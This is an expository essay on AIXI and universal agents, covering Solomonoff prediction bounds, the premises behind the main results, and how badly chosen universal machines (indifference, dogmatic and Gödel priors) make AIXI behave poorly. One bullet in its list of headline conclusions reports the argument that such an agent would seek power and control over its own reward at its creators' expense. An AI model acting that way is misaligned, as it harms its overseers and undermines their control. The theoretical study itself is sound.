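# Which assumptions the main results about AIXI and other universal agents depend on

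## What is a universal agent, and what does it assume?

A universal agent is a mathematical model of an ideal decision-maker that starts with no particular knowledge of its world. It treats every world that a computer program could simulate as a hypothesis, assigns higher probability to worlds with shorter programs, updates those probabilities as evidence arrives, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The standard example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and developed mathematically in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). No computer can run AIXI, so theorists use it as a limiting case. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) compares it to thermodynamics, which engineers understand well but cannot use on its own as a design for an engine.

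AIXI joins two older theories. Sequential decision theory, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, finds the best plan for someone who already knows the probabilities. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from 1964, deals with prediction when the probabilities are unknown. Hutter put Solomonoff's distribution into Bellman's equations in place of the unknown true one. Researchers have since drawn strong conclusions from this model about ideal reasoning and about the AI systems that companies now build. Each conclusion depends on only some of the model's assumptions.

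### The loop of action and percept

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history.

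An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. The next percept may depend on the entire history, whereas textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that it depends only on the current state and action. Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that if the whole history counts as the state, no state ever occurs twice, so the agent cannot learn from repeated visits to the same state.

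The notation $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ stands for the probability that environment $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_t$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, so $\nu$ assigns them no probabilities. Percepts may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones.

With ordinary probabilities, the chances of all possible next percepts add up to the probability of the history so far. Universal agents need something looser, a semimeasure, for which the sum may fall short:

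$$\nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t}) \;\ge\; \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

The shortfall arises because some programs stop producing output. For example, a program might toss a coin, then print random bits forever on heads and nothing on tails. It gives probability 1/4 to a first bit of 0 and 1/4 to a first bit of 1, and the missing 1/2 is called the semimeasure loss. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain that no algorithm can determine which programs define proper probabilities, so any complete list of predictors has to include the defective ones. Some theorists interpret the loss as the agent's chance of dying, and this interpretation starts to matter once the agent has goals other than reward. Semimeasures can also describe the agent's policy, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025)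 uses them for both policies and environments.

### A belief over all computable worlds

The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it needs a starting weight for each candidate, based on Kolmogorov complexity. For a string $x$, $K(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ on a chosen universal machine, a computer that can run any program. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) contrasts a string of one million ones, which can be described in a few words, with a random string, which has no description much shorter than itself. For an environment $\nu$, $K(\nu)$ is the complexity of its position in a fixed list of all the candidates.

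The universal mixture is the weighted sum

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) \;=\; \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, and the weights add up to at most one. Strictly, the sum runs over all lower semicomputable environments, which are those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with no guarantee of how close the approximation is at any point. A second recipe sums $2^{-\ell(p)}$ over every program $p$ of length $\ell(p)$ whose output begins with the given percepts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) treats the two recipes as equivalent, though the two do not always give identical numbers.

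Since no term in the sum is negative, the mixture gives every event at least $2^{-K(\nu)}$ times the probability that $\nu$ gives it. This property is dominance, and a good deal of the theory follows from it. Learning is Bayes' rule. After a history, the new weight of $\nu$ is its old weight times the probability it gave to the percepts that occurred, divided by the probability that the mixture gave them:

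$$w(\nu \mid \text{history}) \;=\; w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}.$$

### Value, and the definition of AIXI

A sum of rewards over an endless future may be infinite, which would make policies impossible to compare. The standard remedy is a discount: a sequence of nonnegative numbers $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ with a finite total, by which the agent multiplies its rewards. The value of a policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ is then the expected discounted reward from now on,

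$$V_\nu^\pi(\text{history}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\!\left[\,\frac{\gamma_t r_t + \gamma_{t+1} r_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+2} r_{t+2} + \cdots}{\gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+2} + \cdots} \;\Big|\; \text{history}\right].$$

Dividing by the sum of the remaining discount factors keeps the value between 0 and 1 when the rewards lie between 0 and 1. The most common discount is geometric, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below one.

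AIXI is the policy that maximizes value in the universal mixture: the $\pi$ with the highest $V_\xi^\pi$. An agent that knew the true environment $\mu$ would maximize $V_\mu^\pi$, and Hutter remarks that there would be nothing new in that. The novelty is the swap of $\mu$ for $\xi$. For an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and no discounting within it, Hutter's 2009 survey puts the whole definition on one line. In the notation used above, with $\xi$ computed by the second recipe, it reads:

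$$a_t \;=\; \arg\max_{a_t}\,\sum_{e_t}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\,\sum_{e_m}\;(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each possible future is a complete sequence of actions and percepts. The last factor, $\xi$, is the total weight of all programs that would produce those percepts on the universal machine in response to those actions. The formula multiplies this weight by the reward that the future brings. The calculation then runs backwards from the last step to the present, averaging over percepts and maximizing over actions, because the agent controls only its actions.

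AIXI's formula has no bonus for exploration. The agent values an experiment only for what its result may add to later reward, and Genewein and colleagues note that it stops exploring once it is certain enough. The theorist still has to choose the universal machine and the discount. When two actions tie, AIXI may take either.

### A small example

Suppose an agent faces a box with two buttons. Each press gives a reward of 1 or 0. The agent considers only three hypotheses about the box, with made-up lengths of 2, 3 and 4 bits.

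| Hypothesis | Length | Starting weight | Chance that left pays | Chance that right pays | Share of belief after left pays 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The starting weights add up to 7/16, so dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If the agent cares only about the next reward, it presses left, because its expected reward is 4/7 × 1 + 2/7 × 1/2 + 1/7 × 0 = 5/7 for the left button and 2/7 for the right.

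The box pays 0. Under A this could not happen, so A drops to zero and stays there. B gave the outcome a chance of 1/2, which cuts its weight from 1/8 to 1/16. Under C the outcome was certain, so C keeps its 1/16. B and C now share the belief equally, although B began with twice the weight. The left button now promises 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4 and the right button 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4, so the agent presses right. (Looking two steps ahead would not have changed the first press, because in this box both buttons happen to be equally informative.)

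AIXI performs the same calculation with infinitely many hypotheses and a tree of possible futures. It was also designed to remove a weakness of the toy agent. If the box gave a reward on every third press, regardless of the button, the toy agent could never learn this because the rule is not in its table.

### Eight premises

Some of the model's premises appear in the formulas, and others are built into the setting.

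1. *Computable world.* Some program computes the probabilities of the true environment. Hutter presents this as the only assumption that AIXI makes about its surroundings. Leike offers physical grounds for it: current quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable theories, and a finite volume with finite energy holds a finite amount of information. Genewein and colleagues call the underlying conjecture widely accepted but not undisputed, and cite Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness may involve incomputable physics.

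2. *Positive weight for every hypothesis.* No candidate starts at zero. Bayes' rule only multiplies, so a hypothesis that starts at zero remains there whatever the evidence. Together with a computable world, this premise gives realizability, also known as a grain of truth: the true environment is among the hypotheses with positive weight.

3. *Simplicity weighting.* The weight of a hypothesis is $2^{-K}$, measured on the chosen universal machine. This goes beyond the previous premise, since endless other ways of assigning weights also leave every hypothesis above zero.

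4. *Bounded and computable utility.* Utility is the number the agent tries to make large, which for AIXI is the discounted sum of rewards. Rewards stay within fixed limits, and a program can compute the discount. With unbounded rewards the expected total may be infinite, and then "the best action" may have no clear meaning.

5. *Summable discount.* The discount weights have a finite total. A fixed lifetime is a special case, in which the weights are zero after the last step.

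6. *Unlimited computation.* The agent evaluates the infinite sum and the whole tree of futures exactly, at no cost in time. Hutter argues that this does not make the problem of intelligence trivial. Exhaustive search would settle chess, but driving a car would remain unsolved, because nobody has stated precisely what the problem is.

7. *Agent separate from world.* The two sides affect each other only through actions and percepts. Hutter draws them as two machines that share a pair of tapes for messages, each with a private work tape that the other cannot reach. Leike calls this the dualistic model and finds it accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but often false for real-world agents, whose computations happen inside the environment.

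8. *Reward maximization.* The agent pursues the reward number that arrives with each percept. That is a choice, and theorists have studied others. Wyeth and Hutter define versions of AIXI with a wide range of utility functions, and Leike describes knowledge-seeking agents, which pursue information.

A further, mostly technical assumption is that the sets of possible actions and percepts are finite. It helps ensure that a best action exists, and it applies to everything that follows.

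### The headline conclusions

The literature draws the following conclusions from the model.

- In any computable world, the predictions of the universal mixture converge rapidly to the true probabilities (Hutter's 2009 survey credits Solomonoff with the proof).
- AIXI comes to predict correctly how much reward its own policy will bring, a result that Leike calls on-policy value convergence.
- A different universal machine changes Kolmogorov complexity, and the number of prediction errors on a computable sequence, by no more than a constant.
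- No agent has a higher expected reward under the universal mixture, and AIXI therefore has the top score on Legg-Hutter intelligence, a measure of average performance over all computable environments.
- AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in one.
- AIXI "behaves optimal in any computable environment", in the words of Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, and is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", in those of his 2003 account.
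- An agent of this kind would seek power, and control over its own reward, even at its creators' expense. Wyeth and Hutter call this arguable and cite a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne.
- Training a large network to predict internet-scale data approximates universal prediction, and the approximation improves with scale, on a view that Genewein and colleagues set out.

### Testing whether a conclusion needs a premise

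We can test a premise by removing it, keeping the others, and checking whether the conclusion still follows. The premise is unnecessary if the proof still works without it, and necessary if there is a counterexample in which the other premises hold but the conclusion fails. If the proof breaks but nobody has found a counterexample, the question is open. A broken proof is weaker evidence than a counterexample that the premise is needed, and the two are easy to confuse in discussions of AIXI.

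Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an environment with two actions, "wait" and "press". The first press, at step $t$, gives a reward of $1 - 1/t$, and nothing else gives any reward. Without a summable discount, a reward counts the same whenever it comes, so pressing later is always better: the reward is 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Yet an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so no policy maximizes value. With a discount of $0.9^t$, the discounted reward is about 0.486 at step 3, 0.492 at step 4 and 0.472 at step 5, so the agent should press at step 4. The conclusion that an optimal policy exists therefore depends on the summable discount.

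A weaker assumption could still replace one described as "needed". Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function, roughly one where a long enough initial stretch of history determines the utility to within any chosen margin. Discounted, bounded rewards have this property. The waiting game doesn't, because a history of waiting forever is worth 0, while histories that match it for the first million steps can be worth almost 1.

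Whether an assumption is needed also depends on the result. Solomonoff's convergence result is about passive prediction and involves no rewards, so it needs neither a summable discount nor reward maximization.

Simplicity weighting is a less obvious case. Leike's proof that an agent learns the value of its own policy begins with dominance, which requires only that the true environment have some positive weight. He then shows that the agent's forecasts under its own policy merge with the true probabilities, so its value estimates become accurate too. The argument works for any positive weights over any countable list of environments that includes the true one, however the weights vary with complexity. But the weights can matter a great deal to whether the agent chooses a good policy. Leike and Hutter construct a set of weights, positive for every hypothesis, under which AIXI follows an arbitrary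 computable policy for as long as it expects more than a very small reward from that policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "theoretical gold standard" but also warns that it may never come to act optimally under a badly chosen prior.

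## Why does universal prediction work?

Solomonoff's theory describes a forecaster that watches a sequence without influencing it. Symbols $x_1, x_2, \dots$ arrive one at a time from an unknown source $\mu$, and before each symbol the forecaster assigns a probability to every possible value. The universal mixture $\xi$ makes these forecasts by Bayes' rule, and they become accurate on every computable source. The proof takes only a few lines and depends less on simplicity and computability than one might expect.

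### From dominance to a finite total error

The proof starts from dominance. With $w(\mu)$ for the starting weight of the true source, it reads, for every string,

$$\xi(x_{1:n}) \;\ge\; w(\mu)\,\mu(x_{1:n}).$$

If the mixture gives the true distribution a weight of 1/8, it assigns every string at least 1/8 of its true probability, however long the string is.

The next ingredient is a measure of how far a forecast is from the truth. The Kullback-Leibler divergence at step $t$ is

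$$D_t \;=\; \sum_a \mu(a \mid x_{<t})\,\ln\frac{\mu(a \mid x_{<t})}{\xi(a \mid x_{<t})}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. If the true chance of a 1 is 0.9 and the forecast is 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37.

The probability of a whole string is the product of its step-by-step probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The expected divergences therefore add up to an expression about whole strings, which is exactly what dominance limits:

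$$\mathbb{E}_\mu \sum_{t=1}^{n} D_t \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\mu \ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})} \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

The length $n$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so the limit holds however long the sequence runs.

It remains to convert divergence into ordinary error. By a standard inequality, the squared differences between the two forecasts, summed over the possible symbols, never exceed $D_t$. (In the example they come to 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, which is below 0.37.) Putting in the simplicity weight $w(\mu) = 2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives Solomonoff's convergence theorem, in the form found in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026):

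$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu \sum_a \bigl(\xi(a \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(a \mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2 \;\le\; K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

Infinitely many errors can have a finite total only if they shrink towards zero, so the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

### What the bound allows

If the shortest description of the true source is 100 bits long, the total squared error over infinitely many steps is at most 100 × 0.693, or about 69. The average over the first million steps is therefore at most 0.00007 per step.

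If the symbols are bits, a forecast that misses the true probability by 0.1 adds a squared error of 0.01 for each of the two values, or 0.02 in all. The expected number of forecasts that miss by 0.1 or more is therefore at most 69.3/0.02, or about 3,470. For misses of 0.5 or more, the limit is about 139. We cannot tell from the theorem when these bad forecasts will occur.

Leike gives a simpler argument for deterministic sequences. Suppose the forecaster always guesses the symbol to which the mixture gives the highest probability. Whenever the guess is wrong, the mixture gave the actual symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so its probability for the whole sequence so far falls by at least half. By dominance, that probability always stays above $2^{-100}$, so the forecaster can make at most 100 wrong guesses.

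When the source is random, even a forecaster that knows $\mu$ sometimes guesses wrong. For $K = 100$, Leike's bound on the mixture's additional mistakes is about 139 plus 23.5 times the square root of the informed forecaster's expected number of mistakes. If that number is 10,000, the bound is about 2,500. If it is a million, the bound is about 23,700, or only 2.4 percent of that number. The square-root term comes from sources that behave almost like fair coins. If the true probabilities of a binary source always stay at least 0.1 away from 1/2, the expected number of additional mistakes over all time is at most 693.

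Convergence is very slow in another respect. Leike notes that, on a computable sequence, the probability the mixture gives to the correct next symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function. For example, the hypothesis that a pattern holds until step one billion and then breaks has a short description, because one billion is easy to describe, and no data before that step count against it.

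### Which premises the proof uses

The derivation assumes that the true source has a positive weight and that the weights add up to at most 1. Uncountably many positive numbers never have a finite sum, so the class of hypotheses must be countable, meaning that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The derivation doesn't require the symbols to be independent of one another or the source to behave the same way at all times.

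Computability matters only because it makes the class of sources countable. Every program is a finite string, so we can list all programs and therefore all computable sources. The proof also works for any other countable class, including one with incomputable members.

Complexity enters only at the end, as the value of $w(\mu)$. The survey *Algorithmic Information Theory* mentions that any decreasing function of $K$ could serve as the weighting, such as $2^{-K}$. Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, suggests the weight $1/(k(k+1))$ for the $k$-th hypothesis on a list in any order. These choices change only the constant in the theorem.

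| Choice of weights | Weight of the true source | Limit on total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, 1,000 hypotheses | 1/1,000 | 6.9 |
| Equal, 1,000,000 hypotheses | 1/1,000,000 | 13.8 |
| Simplicity, $K$ = 100 | $2^{-100}$ | 69.3 |
| Simplicity, $K$ = 1,000,000 | $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ | 693,147 |

Equal weights work very well here when the list of hypotheses is finite, but if the list is infinite, some hypotheses must get less weight than others.

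Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff induction* that dominance is the property that provably makes the mixture reliable, and that it's unclear what is added by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations. Sterkenburg is replying to the frequent claim that Solomonoff's theory justifies Occam's razor.

Part of Sterkenburg's case is a theorem about the second recipe for the mixture, which adds up $2^{-\ell(p)}$ over programs. This weight is the probability that fair coin tosses would spell out the program $p$, and the theorem shows that biased coins lead to the same family of universal mixtures. With a coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten, a program of ten 1s has a probability of 0.35 and a program of ten 0s has a probability of one in ten billion, although both are ten bits long. The same mixtures can therefore be described without making shorter programs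 automatically more probable, and they are just as dominant under that description. Sterkenburg (2016) had already argued that the theory's characteristic assumption is computability, and that its so-called simplicity preference is better understood in terms of computability.

### Simplicity and short data

Many researchers nevertheless regard simplicity as central. Hutter calls Occam's razor the key concept for defining and solving induction problems. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) connects Solomonoff's theory with neural networks' bias toward simple functions.

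The best argument that the choice of prior matters is that nobody has infinite data. The log-loss of a forecast is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the symbol that then occurred. A forecaster that gives every bit a probability of 1/2 loses one bit per step, or 1,000 bits on a 1,000-bit record. If a prior gives the true source a weight of $2^{-100}$, the mixture will lose at most 100 bits more than the true source does, which is a useful guarantee for a record of this length. If the weight is $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, the mixture may lose up to a million bits more, so the guarantee is useless here. The mixture's predictions converge in the limit under both priors, but the weight determines whether the guarantee is useful for the amount of data anyone will actually have.

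I think this argument correctly shows why the true source should have a large weight, but simplicity weighting gives it one only if it has a short description. The weights add up to at most one, so a prior that gives more to simple sources has less left for complicated ones. If the shortest description of the true source is a million bits long, the simplicity prior's guarantee is worthless. The argument therefore also depends on the assumption that the world's regularities have short descriptions.

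How short a description is also depends on the language it is written in. Sterkenburg points out that every probability distribution corresponds to some system of description lengths, in which something with weight $w$ has a description of $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. In that sense, every prior assigns more weight to what is simpler under its own definition of simplicity.

Supporters answer with the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can run the programs of any other once it has an interpreter, so changing the machine alters $K$ by at most a constant. If the interpreter is 10,000 bits long, the limit on total squared error in the example rises from 69 to about 7,000 but stays finite. Leike concludes that universal prediction succeeds eventually even with a terrible choice of machine, but that every guarantee for a finite stretch of data depends on the choice. (An agent that acts can do much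 worse, because a bad prior may stop it from collecting the data that would correct it.) Sterkenburg adds that for two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per symbol vanishes as a sequence grows, but that someone who picks the two machines after the sequence is fixed can make the ratio between their probabilities as large as they like.

Convergence also helps less when the mixture is approximated. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that different computable approximations do not always converge with one another, so more data may not remove the differences between them.

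### How large can the class be?

Solomonoff's theorem is about the next symbol. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins covers all future events at once, including events that no finite record can settle, such as every raven ever observed being black. It requires absolute continuity, which means that the forecaster must give a positive probability to any event that has one under the true source. The largest gap between the forecaster's probabilities and the true ones, taken over all future events, then shrinks to zero with probability 1. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* presents the theorem as a result about two people who hold different prior beliefs and watch the same data. If each gives a positive probability to every event that the other considers possible, both can be sure that their opinions will merge.

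Dominance implies absolute continuity, but absolute continuity does not imply dominance. In Leike's example, a source produces 1s with probability 2/3 until the first 0, and from then on behaves like a fair coin. The forecaster treats it as a fair coin throughout. On a run of $t$ 1s, the forecaster's probability is $(3/4)^t$ times the true one, so it does not stay above any fixed positive fraction of the true probability, and dominance fails. But a 0 eventually appears with probability 1, and after that the forecaster's predictions match the true probabilities, so absolute continuity still holds.

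Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the converse of the Blackwell-Dubins theorem in 1994: a forecaster whose opinions about the whole future merge with the truth must satisfy absolute continuity. This strong kind of learning therefore requires a form of realizability.

Predicting the next symbol requires weaker assumptions than predicting the whole infinite future. Leike considers a coin whose chance $r$ of landing on 1 is an incomputable number. The long-run share of 1s equals $r$ with probability one under the true source but with probability zero under the universal mixture. Their predictions about the infinite future therefore never merge, and the total divergence between them is infinite. The mixture's forecasts for the next toss still come close to $r$ on all but a fraction of tosses that tends to zero, because the mixture includes coins with rational biases arbitrarily close to $r$.

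Suppose $r$ is close to 0.7. A hypothesis that is off by 0.01 has an expected divergence of about 0.00024 per toss, and one that is off by 0.001 has about 0.0000024. A more precise hypothesis has a longer description, but the extra length counts only once, while the divergence from imprecision accumulates with every toss. The average divergence per toss therefore falls to zero.

A countable class is sufficient for prediction but not necessary, since prediction also works for coins of every possible bias, which form an uncountable class. Ryabko (2009), in *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes*, describes a much larger example, the class of stationary sources, whose statistics do not change over time. One countable mixture predicts all of them when error is measured by average divergence.

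Ryabko then proves that, for any class of sources, if some forecaster succeeds on every member, so does a mixture of countably many members. This holds whether success is measured by merging in the Blackwell-Dubins sense or by average divergence. Ryabko's 2020 book adds a version for finite data. For any class and any rival forecaster, there is a mixture whose expected loss over $n$ symbols exceeds the rival's by at most $8 \log n$ plus much smaller terms, on every source in the class. Over a million symbols, the main term is about 160 bits. The theorem does not show how to find the mixture.

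Some restriction on the sources is unavoidable. Given any forecaster, we can build a sequence by always choosing the bit to which it gives the lower probability. The forecaster then loses at least one bit at every step, which is no better than guessing. (If the forecaster is computable, so is this sequence, and for that reason no computable forecaster can be universal.)

### Prediction when no hypothesis is true

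Sterkenburg finds it hard to evaluate the claim that nature produces only computable sequences, but any forecasting method that people can carry out is plausibly computable. This suggests a weaker goal, in which we treat the hypotheses as forecasters, none of which has to be true, and ask whether the mixture predicts nearly as well as the best of them. Sterkenburg compares this with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, that it may fail but will succeed if any method can.

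Dominance answers the question immediately. Taking logarithms on both sides gives, for every hypothesis $\mu_i$ with weight $w_i$ and every string,

$$-\log_2 \xi(x_{1:n}) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mu_i(x_{1:n}) \;+\; \log_2\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

The left-hand side is the mixture's total log-loss, and the first term on the right is the rival forecaster's. The difference is called regret. For a computable forecaster with a 100-bit description, the regret is at most 100 bits. If that forecaster has a total log-loss of 6,000 bits on 10,000 days of rain records, the mixture's is at most 6,100 bits.

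This formula contains no expected value and no true source. The bound holds for every individual sequence, whatever produced it. Ryabko admits that this may take some time to absorb, because one expects the constant to depend on where the data come from, but it depends only on the starting weight. Bounded regret therefore doesn't require the world to be computable.

Bounded regret is much weaker than finding the truth, because every computable forecaster may be bad. For example, on the sequence built to defeat the universal mixture, the mixture loses at least $n$ bits on the first $n$ symbols, so by the inequality above, any forecaster with a 100-bit description loses at least $n - 100$. The mixture has bounded regret relative to these forecasters, but they all do about as badly as random guessing. A forecaster with access to the sequence, which is incomputable, would lose nothing.

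The guarantee also does not ensure convergence on every sequence. Sterkenburg explains that the mixture can fail to converge to the correct next bits even when some forecaster in the class does. Regret is a running total, so it can stay low despite occasional bad forecasts if the mixture predicts better than that forecaster in between. For any two universal mixtures, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge to each other.

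Countability matters here, although it wasn't needed when the true source belonged to the class. Ryabko constructs an uncountable class of forecasters over the symbols 0, 1 and 2 on which every Bayesian mixture fails. The class has one forecaster for each sequence of 0s and 1s in which the share of 1s settles at, say, 11 percent. As long as the data match its sequence, the forecaster gives 1 a probability of 0.11 and 0 a probability of 0.89. After the first mismatch, it predicts 2 forever.

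Each forecaster in the class loses about half a bit per symbol on its own sequence. A mixture over the class loses another half a bit per symbol on average, because it has to spread its weight over uncountably many sequences, so it does no better than giving 0 and 1 equal probability. A simple forecaster from outside the class, which mostly just gives 1 a probability of 0.11 at every step, does as well as the best member. Ryabko advises choosing a class large enough to contain the true source, even if that makes accurate prediction impossible, because a mixture over a class that leaves it out may be useless. The universal mixture avoids this failure because there are only countably many programs.

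## Does the choice of universal machine matter?

Changing the universal machine adds at most a constant to a forecaster's total error, but AIXI has no such guarantee. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unlucky choice of machine can make AIXI behave badly indefinitely.

New data can correct a forecaster's bad prior, because each new symbol tests every hypothesis. An agent, however, sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. If its prior makes the right-hand button look dangerous, it presses the left-hand one and may get no evidence about the right-hand one.

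### The indifference prior

Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. Leike and Hutter build a machine that treats the first $m$ bits of every program as a mask. At each step where the mask has a 1, the machine flips the agent's action before passing it to the rest of the program, which runs on an ordinary universal machine. All $2^m$ masks have equal weight, so the agent's belief averages over every pattern of flips.

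In the earlier example of the box with two buttons, the expected reward of the first press was 5/7 for the left button and 2/7 for the right. With a one-bit mask, half of the weight goes to versions of the box in which the buttons are swapped, so the expected reward for each button is (5/7 + 2/7)/2 = 1/2. Over $m$ steps, the same averaging makes the first $m$ percepts independent of the first $m$ actions. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

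This prior is perfectly neutral about actions, since relabelling them at any step leaves it unchanged. An agent with such a prior has no reason to choose one action over another. A useful prior therefore has to give some hypotheses about what actions do more probability than others.

The indifference prior is also easy to recognize as odd, because its machine has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer and works only for the lifetime it was built for.

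### The dogmatic prior

The second construction also works for agents with an endless future. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always press left", and any universal mixture $\xi$. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows $\pi$, and that gives zero reward forever after the first departure. A program can approximate $\xi$ from below and check the agent's actions against $\pi$, so $\nu$ is one of the hypotheses in the universal class. Leike and Hutter then define a new belief,

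$$\xi' \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu \;+\; \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. This is still a universal mixture, because the $\xi$ inside it gives every environment some weight.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the threatening hypothesis $\nu$ has weight 0.5 and $\xi$ has weight 0.05, so their shares of the total are about 0.91 and 0.09. While the agent follows $\pi$, both give every percept the same probability, so Bayes' rule never changes these shares.

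If the agent departs from $\pi$, it expects no reward from $\nu$ and at most the maximum reward of 1 from $\xi$, so departing is worth at most 0.91 × 0 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.09. If it continues with $\pi$, both parts predict the same rewards. If they predict an average of 0.12 from pressing left, the agent keeps pressing left, even if the right-hand button would pay 1 every time. It departs from $\pi$ only if the reward it expects from $\pi$ falls to about 0.1 or below.

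The agent's forecasts of its own rewards can be excellent throughout. Leike and Hutter give the example of a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If $\pi$ gets every third bit right, a dogmatic AIXI earns an average of 1/3, while random guessing earns 1/2. (An agent that looks only one step ahead does succeed at this task.)

For any computable policy and any margin, there is a universal machine on which AIXI performs within that margin of the policy in every environment. If the agent has a finite lifetime, the policy need not be computable. Leike extends the result to other Bayesian agents whose environments include irreversible mistakes, provided the prior weights can be chosen freely. Adding deliberate exploration can free the agent from the influence of these choices, but exploration has its own dangers.

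### Can we rule out unnatural machines?

Leike and Hutter call the machines behind these priors unnatural. One possible test is compiler length, the number of extra bits needed to run one machine's programs on another. The table below gives upper bounds from their paper and from Leike's thesis, where $U$ is the ordinary reference machine. The third row is for another construction by Leike.

| Prior | Bits needed to run the bad machine on $U$ | Bits needed to run $U$ on the bad machine |
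|---|---|---|
| Indifference | $K(U) + K(m)$ + constant | $m$ |
| Dogmatic | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon)$ + constant | $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, rounded up |
| Gödel | $K(U) + K(\text{Peano arithmetic})$ + constant | 0 |

Requiring short compilers in both directions excludes the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because a lifetime of a million steps needs a million bits in the last column. It does not exclude the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which needs only 4 bits in that column, and a policy like "always press left" adds very little in the other direction. A difference of 4 bits would raise a forecaster's limit on wrong guesses by only four, but it can be enough to keep an agent from ever trying the other button.

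A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the agent keep to its policy $\pi$ even when the rewards are poor, and this also requires only a short compiler. Every universal mixture includes the hypothesis that the world will behave as the mixture predicts until step $k$ and then give reward 1 forever. This hypothesis has weight roughly $2^{-K(k)}$, which the first $k$ percepts cannot change. The expected value of $\pi$ after $k$ steps therefore cannot fall much below $2^{-K(k)}$, however bad the rewards have been. A compiler of a few dozen bits plus a constant is enough to keep the agent following $\pi$ for the first million steps, whatever happens.

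Leike's Gödel prior is an even clearer case of a bad machine that passes the test. It targets AIXI*tl*, a computable relative of AIXI that runs only programs it can prove do not overstate their own value. The bad machine behaves exactly like $U$ but also searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If it found one, it would report an impossibly high value. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the two machines always produce the same output. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXI*tl* cannot verify any program.

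Leike and Hutter acknowledge another drawback of compiler lengths, which is that they only measure distance from a reference machine that someone still has to choose. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by comparing all universal machines with one another.

Müller's idea was that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. He begins with a string of a million coin tosses, to which an ordinary machine gives a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. We can alter the machine so that the one-bit program "0" prints this string, while for any program beginning with "1" it ignores the first bit and runs the rest as before. The altered machine is still universal, yet it gives the string a probability above 1/2. It needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary machine, whereas the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it.

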